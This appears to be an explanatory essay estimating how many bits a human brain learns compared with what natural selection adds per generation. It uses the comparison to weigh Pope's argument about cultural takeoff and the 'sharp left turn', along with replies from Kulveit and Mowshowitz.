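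Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that learning English grammar takes only 697 bits. They added up the bits needed to group the words correctly in 111 textbook sentences meant to cover the main constructions of English. A three-word sentence can be grouped in two ways, as in "Bill [met John]" and "[Jill's sister] cried", so knowing the right grouping takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so it takes about 14 bits. They assumed that the learner already knows that sentences divide into nested pairs.

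In a test of word-frequency knowledge, 251 people judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time. From this, Mollica and Piantadosi inferred that people sort words into about four levels of frequency, which takes 2 bits per word. Their calculation assumes that people get every pair from the same level wrong, but guessing would get half of those pairs right. Correcting for this gives about two levels, or 1 bit per word, which is their low estimate.

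Word meanings make up 96% of the total, and the estimate for them rests on the weakest evidence. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess treats each meaning as a small region in a space with 300 dimensions, a number taken from earlier models of word meaning. Someone who learns the word "accordion" knows roughly where its meaning lies in that space, but may be unsure whether the word covers concertinas. Mollica and Piantadosi compared the distances between near and distant neighbors in a database of English words and arrived at about one bit per dimension, or 300 bits per word.

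Their formula appears to be missing a factor of two. When a bell curve narrows from a standard deviation of R to one of r, uncertainty falls by log₂(R ÷ r) bits per dimension, but they use half that. Correcting it would raise the best guess for meanings to 24 million bits, still below their high estimate. The total also omits much that speakers know, including tone of voice, which words tend to occur together and how particular people talk. The order of magnitude, around 10 million bits, is therefore more reliable than the figure of 1.5 megabytes.

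At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per second, a person would retain about 115,000 bits in a waking day, 60 times what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate language requires per day. Much of the difference may be knowledge of people, places, events and facts. But if most of what people remember after a few days is gone within a few years, lasting memory could hold far fewer than 10⁹ bits. The total is unlikely to be much below 10⁷ bits, given the language estimate, and the throughput estimate limits conscious learning to about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits.

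### Why the synapses give only a ceiling

Counting the brain's parts gives much larger estimates. Most neuroscientists think learning works largely by changing synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another. The number of bits a synapse could store depends on how many different strengths it can reliably have.

In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used an electron microscope to reconstruct a piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one neuron's output fiber formed two or more synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Such synapses have experienced the same signals on both sides, so they would have the same strength if the brain set strength with perfect precision. Strength is closely related to size, which the microscope can measure. The closer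 in size the synapses in a pair are, the more distinct strengths can fit into the natural range.

Zheng and Meister use 5 bits per synapse, which corresponds to 32 distinct strengths. With about 10¹⁴ synapses, the whole brain could store 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or about 60 terabytes, which they round to 50. Merkle gives a range of estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses, so the capacity could be ten times lower or higher.

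This measures what could be stored, whatever a person has learned, so it is not one of the four bandwidth quantities either. Describing the strength of each of a newborn's synapses also takes 5 bits, although experience has hardly affected them. Counting two bits for every protected base of a genome has the same problem. To count learned bits, one would have to compare the synapses of people who had a certain experience with those of people who did not, and measure how much the two distributions differ.

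Retrieval is a further limit. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read out every stored bit. A brain has to recover its memories through the firing of neurons, and many different synaptic settings may produce the same behavior.

Zheng and Meister estimate that the brain gets at most 6 × 10⁹ bits from the genome and 3 × 10¹⁰ from experience. The total is less than 5 gigabytes, or about a ten-thousandth of what the synapses could hold, which suggests that the brain uses little of its capacity. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain has plenty of room to store information inefficiently or in many copies. But it could not store everything it sees, because the output of one retina, at 10 million bits per second, would fill the synapses' 5 × 10¹⁴ bits in about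 two and a half years of waking life.

Even the upper limit based on synapse counts assumes that synapses store memories. In *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate*, Cook (2026) collects evidence against a purely synaptic account. Most of the tiny outgrowths that carry synapses in the hippocampus are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook speculates that neurons store lasting memories through the activity of their genes. If so, counting synapses would not measure how much lasting memory a brain can hold, but estimates from behavior would stand, because they depend only on what people can recall.

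### The genomic bottleneck

The brain's wiring contains far more detail than a genome could specify. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) sets out what a full description of the synapses would involve. The simplest version identifies the neurons and terminals that each synapse connects, and more detailed ones add its position and size. Identifying one neuron among about 10¹¹ takes 37 bits, so listing only the receiving neuron for each of 10¹⁴ synapses would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times the most that a human genome can store.

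Yet animals are born with complex abilities. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) mentions spiders that can build a web soon after birth, whales that can swim and monkeys that fear snakes. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds newly hatched turtles that head for the sea and mice that react to a looming shape. Cook notes that laboratory mice bred in cages run for cover at images of predators that no mouse in the colony has met for generations.

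Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and one of Shuvaev's coauthors, calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Inherited instructions for wiring the brain have to fit in the genome, so they must be compact rules that a growing embryo can use to build useful circuits. Chance and experience determine the details the rules leave open.

The retina is an example of how such rules can work. According to Zheng and Meister, it has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types. Neurons of each type are spread evenly across it and connect according to type. A 100-by-100 table of connection strengths between types would have 10,000 entries, or 50,000 bits at 5 bits per entry. Changing one gene can alter the wiring in the same way at thousands of places. Engineers similarly design image-recognition networks to apply one small set of weights to every part of the picture.

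Shuvaev and colleagues tested the idea with artificial neural networks, using a large network to represent the brain and a much smaller one to represent the genome. The small network took labels for two neurons in the large one and output the strength of their connection, so it had to capture the wiring in a short general rule. The researchers could compress several standard kinds of network by orders of magnitude, and the large network's performance before any learning of its own could still approach that of a fully trained network.

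The experiment supports Zador's claim that a short description can produce a competent network, at least on tasks such as recognizing images. It doesn't show that embryos use such rules, or how many bits of the human genome encode them.

### Learning depends on what genes provide

The number of bits an animal learns depends on what it knew at the start. Suppose a young monkey has to find out which one of 1,024 kinds of animal is dangerous. If its brain treats them all as equally likely, it learns 10 bits by finding the answer. If its genes have built a brain that starts out giving snakes a one-in-four chance of being the dangerous kind, the monkey learns only 2 bits when it discovers that snakes are dangerous, because selection has already supplied the other 8.

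The language estimate also depends on how much is assumed to be innate. The philosopher Jerry Fodor favored the view that people are born with their basic concepts. On an extreme version of that view, children already have 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to 40,000 words, which takes about 554,000 bits. That is Mollica and Piantadosi's low estimate for word meanings, and it is less than a twentieth of their best guess. Assuming that the concepts are inherited therefore removes more than 11 million bits from the estimate of lifetime learning, although the adult's vocabulary is the same.

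Genes can also increase the amount an animal learns. A cat raised in the same house as a child hears many of the same sentences but never learns to speak, because its genes build a different brain. If a genetic change of only a few bits made people retain 1% more of their experience, then on Landauer's estimate each person would retain at least 10 million more bits from experience over a lifetime.

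## The size of the ratio and what it depends on

Dividing the estimates of lifetime learning by the estimates of the selection rate gives bandwidth ratios from about 20,000 to 600 billion. One such ratio divides Landauer's total for human memory, which Merkle puts at somewhat over 10⁹ bits, by the 0.29 bits per generation that Kimura derived. Replacing Kimura's figure with the 600 bits per generation of Hledík and colleagues lowers this ratio about 2,000-fold. Counting only language, at the 12.5 million bits that Mollica and Piantadosi estimated, lowers it another 80-fold.

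10⁹ ÷ 0.29 ≈ 3 × 10⁹

10⁹ ÷ 600 ≈ 2 × 10⁶

1.25 × 10⁷ ÷ 600 ≈ 2 × 10⁴

| Selection rate, in bits per generation | Language only (1.25 × 10⁷ bits) | Memory tests (10⁹ bits) | Most a person could take in (3 × 10¹⁰ bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (Haldane's pace of substitution) | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.29 (Kimura) | 4 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
| 3.5 (highest figure from ancient DNA) | 4 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁹ |
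| 600 (limit of Hledík and colleagues) | 2 × 10⁴ | 2 × 10⁶ | 5 × 10⁷ |

Every entry compares the information retained in the genome with the information retained in the brain, though the last column assumes a century without sleep or forgetting. The top three rows have more support than the bottom one because they fit the human genetic data, though very diffuse selection could go undetected in those data. The ratio for language alone would fall to 1,250 if selection added 10,000 bits per generation, as in MacKay's disputed model.

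The choice of row greatly changes how long selection takes to match the learning of a single word. A child who learns which of 40,000 concepts goes with a new word gains about 15 bits, slightly more than a gene pool gains from one complete substitution. Selection needs 53 generations, or some 1,300 years, to add that much at 0.29 bits per generation, but only about eight months at 600 bits per generation.

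The table divides bits per life by bits per generation. A life is longer than a generation, but this makes little difference. At Landauer's rate of 2 bits per waking second, a person retains 1.05 × 10⁹ bits in a 25-year generation and 2.9 × 10⁹ in a 70-year life, so the ratio changes less than threefold.

Mixing measures of signaling and storage would give much larger ratios. Merkle mentions an early estimate by the mathematician John von Neumann that a brain conducts 10²⁰ bits' worth of nerve impulses in a lifetime, but that number measures the signals passing through the brain, not what it retains.

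### Comparing stocks

The gap nearly disappears if one compares everything selection has accumulated with everything one brain remembers.

| Stock | Bits |
|---|---|
| Design of an animal brain, upper limit (Worden) | 10⁷ |
| Genetic information added since the Cambrian (Kimura) | 10⁸ |
| Protected human DNA, at two bits per base | 4–8 × 10⁸ |
| Most the human genome can store | 6 × 10⁹ |
| One person's language | 1.25 × 10⁷ |
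| One person's memory (Landauer) | 10⁹ |
| Most a person could learn from experience | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

Landauer's total is only about ten times Kimura's. Selection takes about 340 million generations to accumulate 10⁸ bits at 0.29 bits per generation, and that many generations offsets nearly all of the 3-billion-fold difference in speed. By these figures, an English speaker has learned about as many bits of language as selection has written into the design of the brain in half a billion years.

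These stocks are less certain than they look in the table. The figure for protected DNA measures the size of that DNA, not the amount of information selection wrote into it, and the totals from Worden and Kimura both depend on the slow classical rates. Even so, a brain's stock is probably within a factor of about a thousand of the genome's, in either direction.

The rate at which a learner gains information indicates how fast it can adjust to something new, and its stock is how much information it has to work with. Each brain has to rebuild its stock from birth, while a genome passes to the next generation nearly intact.

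### One gene pool and many brains

The ratio compares the information selection adds to a whole population's gene pool with what one person learns in a lifetime. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* stresses that one bit per generation is the total for the gene pool, shared among all the genetic variants under selection. A critic could fairly ask why the ratio doesn't also count what everyone in the population learns.

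The ratio for a whole population depends on how much its members' knowledge overlaps, which nobody has measured. Suppose 10,000 people each retain 10⁹ bits. If they shared no knowledge, they would hold 10¹³ distinct bits together, and dividing by 0.29 would give a ratio of 3 × 10¹³. The real ratio is lower, because these people speak one language and know many of the same people and places. If 1% of what each person knows is unique to that person and everyone shares the rest, the population holds about 10¹¹ distinct bits, and the ratio is 3 × 10¹¹. If everyone knows exactly the same things, the ratio is 3 × 10⁹.

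One could count duplicates in both genomes and brains. *Darwinian demons, evolutionary complexity, and information maximization* (Krakauer, 2011) gives a version of the genetic measure, suggested by Eric Smith, that multiplies the KL divergence by the number of individuals. A change of 0.29 bits in a population of 10,000 then counts as 2,900 bits. The 10,000 brains together hold 10¹³ bits, so the population size cancels and the ratio is again 3 × 10⁹.

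The limit of 600 bits already contains the population size, so multiplying it by 10,000 again would be a mistake.

One brain is the right unit for asking how much faster a learner gains information than the natural selection that shaped it. A ratio for the whole population would be better for asking what a society knows, but it would require an estimate of how much people know collectively, counting shared knowledge only once, and no such estimate exists.

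Counting updates instead of bits avoids these problems but ignores how much information each update adds. Pope's figure of 1.2 billion brain updates per generation is close to the 3 × 10⁹ in the table only because the brain and the genome happen to gain similar amounts per update, so it does not confirm the table's ratio. A brain that retains 10⁹ bits over 1.2 billion updates keeps about 0.8 bits from each, and Kimura's single genetic update adds 0.29 bits. If selection added 600 bits per generation instead, the ratio in bits would fall 2,000-fold, but the ratio of updates would not change.

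### What a bit is worth

Knowing when the sun rises on Mars takes as much information as knowing when it rises on Earth, but only the second fact helps anyone on Earth survive. Lachmann, Donaldson-Matasci and Bergstrom (2009), in *The fitness value of information*, use this example to explain why many biologists distrust measurements in bits. Lachmann and colleagues instead measure the value of information by how much it raises a population's long-term growth rate. With logarithms to base 2, each doubling of growth is worth one bit, so one can compare the value of information directly with its quantity.

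In a hypothetical example, each seed of an annual plant must grow into a type suited to wet years or a type suited to dry years. Wet and dry years are equally likely. The wrong type dies without offspring, while the right type leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and 3.5 in a dry one.

A population that produces only the wet type does well until the first dry year, which wipes it out. The best long-run policy is to produce half of each type, so that the population grows 3.5-fold in wet years and 1.75-fold in dry ones. If soil moisture reveals in advance which kind of year is coming, every seed can become the right type, and growth doubles to 7-fold in wet years and 3.5-fold in dry ones. The cue is therefore worth exactly one bit, which is also how much information it contains. The result would be the same with other numbers of offspring in place of 7 and 3.5.

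The cue's information no longer equals the growth it adds when mistakes are less harmful. Suppose the right type leaves 5 offspring in a wet year and 3 in a dry one, while the wrong type always leaves 1. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the best policy without the cue is to make 62.5% of seeds the wet type. The cue still contains one bit but now adds only 0.65 bits to the long-term growth rate. If nine years in ten are wet, the best policy without the cue is to make every seed the wet type, so the cue helps only in dry years. It then contains 0.47 bits and adds 0.16 bits to the growth rate.

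*Shannon Information and Biological Fitness* (Bergstrom and Lachmann, 2004) proved that a perfect cue is never worth more than the information it contains. The 2009 paper extends this to unreliable cues, which are worth at most the mutual information, the amount by which the cue reduces uncertainty about the year's conditions. Both proofs apply to conditions that all individuals face together, such as drought, and to cues that they all read alike.

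Moffett and Eckford (2021), in *Minimal informational requirements for fitness*, ask the reverse question of how little information a given growth rate requires. If each of the plants that die when they guess wrong misreads the soil one time in ten, independently of the others, it has only 0.53 bits of information about the year. But nine-tenths of the plants are right every year, so the population grows 1.8 times as fast as it would without the cue, a gain of 0.85 bits. The gain can exceed the information any one plant has because the plants make their mistakes independently. Perfect sensing would add 0.47 bits of information but only 0.15 bits of growth. If sensing reduces growth by more than about a third of a bit for each bit of information, the extra accuracy lowers net growth.

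The same measure applies to inherited information, and *Sex as information processing* (2021) extends it to sexual reproduction. Suppose that 80% of years are wet and that seeds mismatched to the year die. A population with no information, which splits its seeds evenly, falls one bit short of the growth it would have with perfect foresight. Genes that set the split at 80:20 recover 0.28 bits of this, and a perfect cue recovers the other 0.72. These contributions are of similar size, although selection may have needed many generations to set the split and the plants read the cue in a moment. The inherited split remains useful every year, but the plants need a new cue each time.

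By this measure, the ratio almost disappears for people. If each of 10⁹ learned bits were worth a full bit of fitness, someone who had learned slightly less than the neighbors would leave practically no descendants. A couple can have at most about 20 children, which limits selection to 3.3 bits per generation and also limits the worth of anyone's learning to 3.3 bits above the average.

That is a good reason to think that most learned bits contribute very little to fitness, but it does little to justify replacing the ratio, because the puzzle concerns what people can do. Someone who learns calculus gains an ability whether or not it leads to more children. The language estimate is probably the best available lower bound on useful learning in this broader sense, since people use their vocabulary all the time.

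### Deaths and discarded hypotheses

Krakauer, a theorist at the Santa Fe Institute, compares natural selection to Maxwell's demon. In Maxwell's 1871 thought experiment, a tiny being creates order in a gas by sorting fast molecules from slow ones. Selection sorts genomes through deaths and failures to reproduce. If 1,024 types start out equally common and one takes over, the population gains log₂(1,024), or 10 bits, and loses the other 1,023 types. By Krakauer's formula, the information grows with the logarithm of the number of starting types, so each further bit requires twice as many, although Krakauer writes that the information is proportional to the loss of life.

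An animal can gain the same 10 bits without any deaths. If it begins with 1,024 hypotheses about where to find water and drops all but the right one, only hypotheses have gone. Krakauer shows that several standard models of learning even obey the same equation as selection. In a simple model of learning from reward, for example:

change in an action's probability = learning rate × probability × (its reward − average reward)

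Actions that bring more than the average reward become more common, just as types with above-average fitness do. The two rates can differ so much partly because selection takes a generation to compare types, while a brain can compare two actions within seconds. Learning also works when conditions change too quickly for any genotype to take over.

Krakauer argues from the shared equation that a genome cannot contain more information about its surroundings than the surroundings impose through selection, because selection, like any filter, can sort only by the distinctions it makes. For the same reason, he argues, "what is learnt cannot exceed the complexity of the reward signal."

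Taken literally, this would lower the estimate of lifetime learning. Suppose a person receives one clear reward or disappointment every waking minute, and each settles one yes-or-no question. Over 70 years, that is about 25 million bits, which is twice the best guess for language but only a fortieth of 10⁹. Reaching Landauer's rate would take two such signals every second.

### Learning by prediction

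Brains can also learn by predicting what they will sense next and correcting themselves when they are wrong. This requires no reward, because the next sight or sound provides the correction. Krakauer's paper includes a case of this kind, Bayesian updating, in which evidence selects among hypotheses without any reward, but the paper still states its conclusion in terms of reward.

Memory experiments suggest that people learn far more than they could from rewards. The adults in the picture study described earlier retained nearly 14 bits per picture. A reward for paying attention might have encouraged them to look, but it could not have conveyed what each object looked like.

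Prediction can also make behavior more complex than the reward that prompts it. Someone who has wandered around a town and then discovers that a certain bakery is excellent can walk straight there from the station. If the route has ten junctions with three choices at each, it takes about 16 bits to specify. Discovering that the bread was good supplied perhaps one bit, and the rest came from knowledge of the streets that the walker had picked up earlier without any reward.

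Defending the principle by calling every prediction error an internal reward would make the reward signal as rich as the senses, so the limit would hardly restrict anything. In a lifetime, one eye alone sends the brain about 15 million times as much information as Landauer's total for memory. The more general form of Krakauer's principle still holds: a brain cannot learn more about its surroundings than they reveal. People can raise this limit by making their surroundings richer. Krakauer conjectures that a bird's nest can favor new traits in the birds, which in turn favor better nests. Similarly, a child who grows up among speakers has a language to learn, which a forest would not provide.

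Reward is still important because prediction alone doesn't distinguish what matters. A brain that predicted everything equally well would use much of its memory on details like the pattern of leaves on a path. Inherited preferences and rewards steer attention toward food, faces and speech. So a brain that learns by prediction can retain more than rewards alone would allow, but it is much less certain how much of that is useful.

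### The range that survives

Counting only retained information, one brain most likely learns between 4 million and 20 billion times as much in a lifetime as selection adds to one gene pool in a generation. The low figure compares language alone with the fastest selection that ancient DNA suggests, and the high figure divides Landauer's 10⁹ bits by Haldane's 0.05 bits per generation. The low figure would drop to about 20,000 if selection has been adding information very diffusely across the genome at the limit calculated by Hledík and colleagues, though they think this unlikely.

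## Whether the ratio explains the rise in human capability

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* attributes the rise in human abilities to culture, which began to preserve some of the learning that had previously been lost with each generation. Pope thinks brains had been getting better gradually all along, but that the improvement mattered little until what they learned could be passed on. This explanation does not require a sudden improvement in how the brain learns.

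Pope supports this with a short calculation, which starts from two brain updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation:

1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

The calculation assumes that only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns becomes a lasting part of culture. Selection makes one update per 20-year generation, so Pope concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

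### From updates to bits

This comparison counts updates without accounting for how many bits each one adds. Pope guesses that a brain update accumulates more information than a genetic one. If a brain update adds about one bit, Pope's guess is correct at Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation, and culture's advantage rises to a factor of about 400,000. At Hledík and colleagues' upper limit of 600 bits, a genetic update adds 600 times as much information as a brain update, and the advantage falls to a factor of about 200.

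An advantage of 200 would still be large, since culture would add as much information in one generation as selection adds in 4,000 years. The argument also holds if less than one part in 10,000 survives. If a person retains 10⁹ bits in a lifetime, culture matches Kimura's rate by preserving one part in 3 billion of that, and the upper limit by preserving one part in 1.7 million. So it is fairly safe to say that culture can add information faster than selection, whichever estimate of the ratio is right. But if so little retention is enough, it is harder to explain why only one species had such a rise in capability.

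*The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in human technologies, such as the width of stone points and the thickness of cooking pots, with 503 rates for the bodies of animals. Over 1,000 years, a typical dimension changed by a factor of 1.42 in technologies and 1.06 in animals, which makes technology nearly six times as fast. The difference is larger when measured per generation, because many of the animals breed much more quickly than people do. By that measure, Perreault's fitted equations make technology about 40 times as fast over the same interval.

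The figures 40 and 100,000 are far apart, but they measure different things. The thickness of a pot is a single quantity, while people can change thousands of other things at the same time or invent an object with no predecessor to measure. Perreault also thinks archaeologists miss the fastest changes, because an abrupt change in a tradition looks like the arrival of a different people.

Biological and technological change both appear faster when measured over short intervals, partly because reversals cancel out over long ones. Archaeologists can usually date recent objects more precisely than old ones, so they measure recent change over shorter intervals. This explains some of the apparent acceleration of technology.

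### What other animals have in common with people

Three things could explain the rise in human capability: natural selection produced an animal that learns, that animal gains information much faster than its genes do, or some of what it learns outlasts it. The first two are also true of other animals. Nobody has estimated how much a chimpanzee learns in a lifetime, but if it were a thousandth of Landauer's figure for people, the bandwidth ratio would still be about 3 million at Kimura's rate. Chimpanzees have had brains of this kind for millions of years without a comparable rise in capability, so a large ratio is not enough to explain the human one.

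Many animals also retain some learned behaviour across generations, so retention alone probably doesn't explain the rise in human capability. Chimpanzees have used tools for thousands and perhaps millions of years, and humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex, according to ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024). *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* describes a young Japanese macaque called Imo, who began dipping sweet potatoes in a stream in 1953 to remove the sand. Within a decade the habit had developed into repeated washing in seawater between bites, possibly for the taste. By the 1980s some macaques were stealing washed potatoes, and others had dug pools where thieves would not see them.

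Some traditions even improve. *From Beethoven to Beyoncé* describes bighorn sheep that people had moved to new areas. Sheep whose population had lived in its area for over 200 years migrated twice as efficiently as those whose population had been there for 35 years at most. Each generation had learned the route from its elders and adjusted it.

Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude from such cases that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to people. They think human culture differs in that it can keep accumulating indefinitely. *The transition from animal to human culture* argues instead that animal traditions generally don't improve or become more complex. The two papers disagree about how often animal culture accumulates, but both treat open-ended growth as unique to humans, and the ratio alone doesn't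 produce that growth.

### A model of cultural retention

A simple model makes the difference between retention and growth clearer. Let the stock be the knowledge that a group passes on without genes. Each generation forgets part of it and adds something new:

next stock = (1 − loss) × stock + retained fraction × lifetime learning

The *retained fraction* is the share of what one generation learns that reaches the next by any non-genetic route. In this equation, it includes only knowledge that is new to the group, because relearning what the grandparents knew doesn't add to the group's knowledge.

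If lifetime learning is 10⁹ bits, the retained fraction is Pope's 1 in 10,000, and 10% of the stock is lost per generation, the first generation leaves 100,000 bits. The second keeps 90,000 of those and adds another 100,000, for a total of 190,000, and after ten generations the stock is about 650,000 bits. The amount forgotten grows with the stock until, at 10⁶ bits, each generation forgets as much as the 100,000 bits it adds, and growth stops. The stock reaches 90% of that level in 22 generations, or about 550 years.

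Selection would need more than 3 million generations to add as much at Kimura's rate. A large ratio therefore gives a species with some culture a very fast start, but the start soon ends in a plateau. Different assumptions move the plateau or remove it:

| Assumption | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| As above | Levels off at 10⁶ bits |
| Loss falls to 1% | Levels off at 10⁷ bits |
| Retained fraction rises to 1 in 1,000 | Levels off at 10⁷ bits |
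| Ten people each add different knowledge | Levels off at 10⁷ bits |
| Nothing is forgotten | Grows by 100,000 bits every generation |
| Additions equal 12% of the existing stock | Grows by 2% every generation |

The starting assumptions can't describe a modern society, because a plateau of 10⁶ bits is too low to hold even one language. Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess for English was 12.5 million bits. A group could maintain that much if about a dozen people per generation each made a separate contribution, or if the loss were 0.8% instead of 10%. Pope chose a low retained fraction to be conservative, and it probably is conservative for people.

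Only the last assumption in the table gives accelerating growth. At 2% per generation, the stock of knowledge doubles every 35 generations, or about 875 years. It keeps growing as long as additions, as a share of the stock, exceed losses. The growth rate no longer depends on how much a person learns in a lifetime. But a person who can retain 10⁹ bits eventually cannot learn everything in a stock that keeps doubling, so people have to specialize or store knowledge outside their heads.

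### Why knowledge has to help produce more knowledge

A culture can reach a plateau even if nobody forgets anything. André and Baumard (2020), in *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation*, illustrate this with a short story by Dino Buzzati in which workers keep building the Eiffel Tower higher. They have to climb the tower every morning and come down every evening. Eventually the climb takes the whole working day and the tower stops growing.

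In numbers, suppose people have 30 years in which to learn and invent. They learn existing knowledge at 10 units a year and create new knowledge at 1 unit a year. If the stock is 100 units, they spend 10 years catching up and have 20 left for inventing. If it is 300 units, they have no time left. The equation is:

next stock = 0.9 × stock + 30

This has the same form as the retention model with a 10% loss, but the 10% now stands for time spent catching up. André and Baumard's full version also includes the time people spend on growth and other personal needs, and it levels off too. A larger population approaches the limit in fewer generations but doesn't raise it, because more inventors also create more for everyone to learn. The gain from ten contributors in the table above therefore assumes that people don't all have to know the same things. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition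 Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, likewise found an upper limit when more complex knowledge was harder to learn.

Knowledge that makes people more productive can free more time than it takes to learn, as an elevator could have done for Buzzati's workers. This is true even of knowledge that has nothing to do with learning, such as a better way to grow food. When André and Baumard added this effect to their model, accumulation sped up at first, though in the simplest version it still levelled off later. Knowledge can also become easier to learn relative to its usefulness. Arabic numerals, which replaced Roman ones, are more useful and no harder to master.

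Some versions of their model have two stable levels. If people invest much in knowledge only once their basic needs are met, a poor group can remain at the low level indefinitely. A group that passes a threshold, through luck or a change in its surroundings, climbs to a much higher level without needing any genetic change. *Game-Changing Innovations* reaches a similar result with a model in which innovations alter the conditions for further innovation. It warns against taking a sudden cultural change as evidence of a biological one, and notes that a patchy archaeological record can make gradual change look sudden.

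*Why does human culture increase exponentially?* (Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues, 2008) arrives at the same condition. It starts from historical records in which the number of poems, musical works or scientific discoveries grows exponentially. In its models, transmission alone cannot produce such growth. Culture has to make people more creative, so that a larger stock leads to larger additions. The ratio explains why there was so much learning to save, but without this feedback, saving it would have produced only a higher plateau.

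### Kulveit's objection and Pope's reply

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected in 2023 that animals have always used the opportunity Pope describes, because they pass information to their young in many ways besides genes. They teach their young and are imitated by them, they pass on useful microbes, their hormones affect offspring before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. These channels are so useful that evolution has produced them repeatedly. If saving some of each generation's learning were enough to cause a takeoff, many species should have had one.

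Pope replied that these channels are saturated, meaning they already carry about as much as they can. A saturated channel gives every generation the same boost beyond what its genes alone would provide, so it raises the level of ability but not how fast ability grows. Human culture could carry more and more information, so the speed of learning began to affect the rate of growth as well.

In the retention model, an animal tradition at its plateau fits this description well. It also fits Morgan's remark, quoted by SciTechDaily, that animal cultures and other forms of non-genetic inheritance face "constraints that these systems run-up against and that halt their evolution".

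Kulveit argued that animals pass on little to their young because passing on more would not be worth it, not because they lack the capacity. Monkeys have many neurons that fire both when they perform an action and when they see another monkey perform it, and he took this as a sign that a young animal can copy a great deal from its parents. These neurons are weak evidence about capacity, since watching an action is different from acquiring a lasting skill. But Kulveit is right that a plateau in what animals pass on doesn't show that capacity is the limit, because a plateau would also occur if little more were worth passing on.

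If human capability rose because the cultural channel widened, then culture amounts to more data, and capability should grow with the amount transmitted. Kulveit suggests that the decisive step may have been more like installing new software. An old telephone line could carry much more than a voice call used, so connecting a modem at each end immediately raised the data rate without any change to the wires. Symbolic language might similarly have let brains that could already copy one another transmit much more.

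He makes the point more sharply with an imaginary world in which anyone who recites a particular 128-bit string can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. A population there could have more than enough capacity to transmit 128 bits and still gain nothing for a long time, until someone found the right string. Real innovations that may have had a similar effect include fire, language and trade between specialists. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) notes in its summary of Kulveit's position that researchers have not agreed on which innovation made the difference.

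Pope answered that his argument requires only that the large reserve of unsaved learning was necessary, and that other conditions may have been needed too. That makes the argument easier to defend, but it gives up the original essay's claim that nothing else remained to explain. The ratio then accounts for how much faster culture could change than genes, but not for what set off the growth or why it happened in one lineage.

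### Timing, imitation and understanding

Growth probably did not begin as soon as people could pass on what they had learned. Our species is about 300,000 years old and farming is little more than 10,000 years old, so over 11,000 generations passed before farming began. The retention model reaches its plateau in a few dozen generations. People almost certainly had some culture for most of that time, so something must have changed how it accumulated, perhaps several times.

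Human capability may have risen because copying became accurate enough. In the simulations in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, social learning and large brains evolved under a wide range of conditions when copying was more than 85% accurate, provided that most individuals already learned from others. When most began by learning alone, the threshold was close to 100%. The simulations were deliberately designed to make social learning difficult, which may exaggerate the effect. They still suggest a reason why few species would switch from learning alone to learning from others, since accurate copying helps only if others know something worth copying.

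To get around this problem, Enquist and colleagues propose that individuals may have first become more creative for some other reason, and that their inventions then led selection to favor better copying. That would mean that what brains did on their own changed before retention improved. This conflicts with a simple reading of Pope, in which the learning was already there and only had to be retained.

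Another reply to Pope emphasizes understanding over transmission. People can follow a complicated recipe for removing poison from a food without anyone knowing why it works, and much early culture probably worked this way. Science requires at least some people to know why a method works, which lets them extend it to new cases. Past some threshold, the argument goes, a learner can tell which knowledge is worth acquiring, and everything already on record becomes more useful at once. A slightly more curious schoolchild may score little better than a classmate on a test at age ten, but chooses better books every year and may be far ahead by the end of university.

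This would help explain why growth accelerated again with modern science, long after culture began. It also fits the model, because someone who understands a principle can reconstruct a forgotten step and find new uses for an old result, so less knowledge is lost and additions grow with the stock of knowledge. But understanding isn't fully separate from culture, since nearly everyone who understands calculus was taught it. No experiment has located such a threshold, and the evidence doesn't clearly favor it over better copying or the invention of writing.

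### Whether human history is still evidence

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, questioned whether the size of the ratio matters in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023). Pope had said that repeating the human case would require an inner loop with billions of times more optimization power than the outer loop. Mowshowitz asked why the inner loop would need billions of times more if it only has to be better at the tasks that count.

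The retention model mostly supports him. If people learned only 10⁶ bits in a lifetime, a thousand times less, retaining 1 bit in 10,000 would still add 100 bits per generation, about 340 times Kimura's rate. Once knowledge helps to produce more knowledge, the pace depends on how much is gained compared with how much is lost. Culture could overtake genes with a ratio far below the billions, though a ratio that large makes the first jump larger and more abrupt.

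Mowshowitz also disputes the claim that the human case provides no evidence about other learners. If civilization had developed through slow, steady gains over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible, that history would be somewhat reassuring about AI. He argues that the actual history must therefore be at least a little worrying.

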